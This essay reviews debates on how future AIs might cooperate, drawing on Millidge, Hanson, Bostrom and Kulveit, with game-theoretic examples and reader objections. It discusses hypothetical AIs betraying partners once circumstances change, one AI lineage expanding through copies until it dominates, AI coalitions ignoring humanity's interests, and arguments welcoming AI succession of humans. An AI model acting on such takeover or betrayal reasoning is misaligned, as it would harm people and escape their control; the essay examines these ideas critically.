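The effect of memory is easy to calculate in a standard game. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater earns 5 and its victim earns 0. If the victim remembers and never cooperates with it again, the cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is then the better choice as long as the chance of each further round is at least one half. AIs that expect to deal with each other for thousands of years would easily meet this condition.

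But the calculation assumes that the victim can retaliate. Some abilities that would help AIs cooperate may also make some AIs much more powerful than others. Millidge notes that ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers couldn't trust their generals and tax collectors. An AI could give those jobs to exact copies of itself, so one lineage might expand until it no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

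### Friendship or calculation?

Readers challenged the argument in comments on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. One reader distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. Selection made people care about their friends for their own sake, and this led them to cooperate. A capable AI could work out that cooperation is useful without caring about anyone, just as a good planner can work out that it must eat even if it doesn't feel hungry.

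Millidge thinks limits on computing power would lead AIs to turn successful strategies into general rules, which might then serve as values. The commenter replied that people often drop useful habits. Someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for five years may switch within a day of hearing about a better one. Likewise, an AI that cooperates out of habit could betray its partners as soon as it noticed circumstances had changed.

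Mind-reading could strengthen the case for real friendship, even though Millidge expects it to make much of human morality unnecessary. In the economists' models, unselfish preferences can spread if others can see them. If AIs could inspect each other, they might prefer partners who would stay loyal even when they no longer benefited from it. Selection would then favour caring about one's partners for their own sake, provided agents couldn't fake that care or switch it off later.

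Another commenter thought that evolution could have given tool-using social animals very different instincts from ours, as different as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. On that view, AIs might have values that serve the same purposes as love and honour but that we might not recognise or admire.

### Would the cooperation include people?

Human morality developed among creatures of roughly similar strength who depended on each other for food, defence and help with children. People have treated weaker species very differently. According to Forethought, factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Chickens are very useful to people, so being useful to a stronger species doesn't guarantee a good life.

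AIs may restrain one another and still ignore humanity's interests. Suppose the strongest AI has 60 units of power, ten others have 10 each, and humanity has 5. The ten weaker AIs together have 100, enough to stop the strongest from taking over without humanity's help. If the strongest AI had 102 units, the others would need humanity's 5 to stop it, and people could ask for something in return. That bargaining power might not last long if the AIs were gaining power and humanity wasn't.

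One reader compared a society of cooperating AIs to companies, which sign contracts and protect their reputations. These habits are valuable because they benefit people. The reader did not value companies for their own sake and thought a world containing only companies would be dead.

Millidge accepted much of this, but answered that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, although it did in human evolution, and that the resulting cooperation might not include humans. He suggests making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that they have a reason to band together against one that wants paperclips. Their values could differ as long as the ones they shared were good for people. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in AI society directly.

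More speculatively, he imagines AIs merging into a "super-mind", which would have to offer each newcomer values that the newcomer could accept. A commenter pictured an agent that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power joining a mind that wants paperclips, so that the merged mind cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. If the merged mind maximized the weighted sum of the two products, and each took the same amount of metal, it would never make a staple, because a paperclip would count 99 times as much. The newcomer should ask for 1% of the metal instead. People who joined such a mind would likewise need a guaranteed share of its resources.

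### Should we welcome selected descendants?

Hanson is more willing to accept successors unlike us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future AIs are our descendants and that people are wrong to treat them as invading aliens. He says culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, and AIs are inheriting our culture, including love, art, law and liberty. He adds that evolved creatures usually favour their descendants, even very different ones. He compares holding AI back to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

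Hanson uses "descendant" so broadly in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that it includes a novel that leads others to write similar novels. The descendants he considers most worth indulging share many of our features, need our support, are likely to spread widely, and do little harm to our other descendants. An AI lineage that wiped out humanity would fail badly on the last point. Readers also objected that people can love their children without feeling the same about everything that "descendant" can cover.

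Evolution's tendency to favour descendants also doesn't show whom we should favour. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think the outcome was good.

Hanson makes a better argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict what an AI will want long after its training, so it will probably kill us and create little of value. Hanson answers that this reasoning would apply equally to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. He also doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as they suppose. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to create less value. Hanson thinks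 both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders.

The charge of prejudice depends on whether those expectations are false. Future humans would probably still have bodies like ours, raise children and depend on other people, and these conditions would limit how far their values could drift. AIs start with human culture but may share none of these conditions. Hanson thinks human culture makes people almost as malleable as AIs, and he sees no reason why change should be worse because it happens faster.

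His optimism about inheritance also conflicts with his other expectations. In a conversation that Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson said his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. If so, AIs will keep the love and laughter they inherit only where these help them, or at least do them little harm. When another participant worried that AIs might want nothing but profit, Hanson answered that people already want profit. But most people also want many other things, and Bostrom fears that competition will remove those other things.

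In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who helped to organise the workshop where Millidge spoke, calls ideologies that present humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable "both false and dangerous". He thinks they spread largely because they comfort people who are building AI and also worry about its effects. That could explain their popularity, but it doesn't show that they are false, so his case against them has to rest on other grounds. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that we understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand the world over to AIs. Those people would be deciding what their successors valued, which nobody would do if competition brought about the handover.
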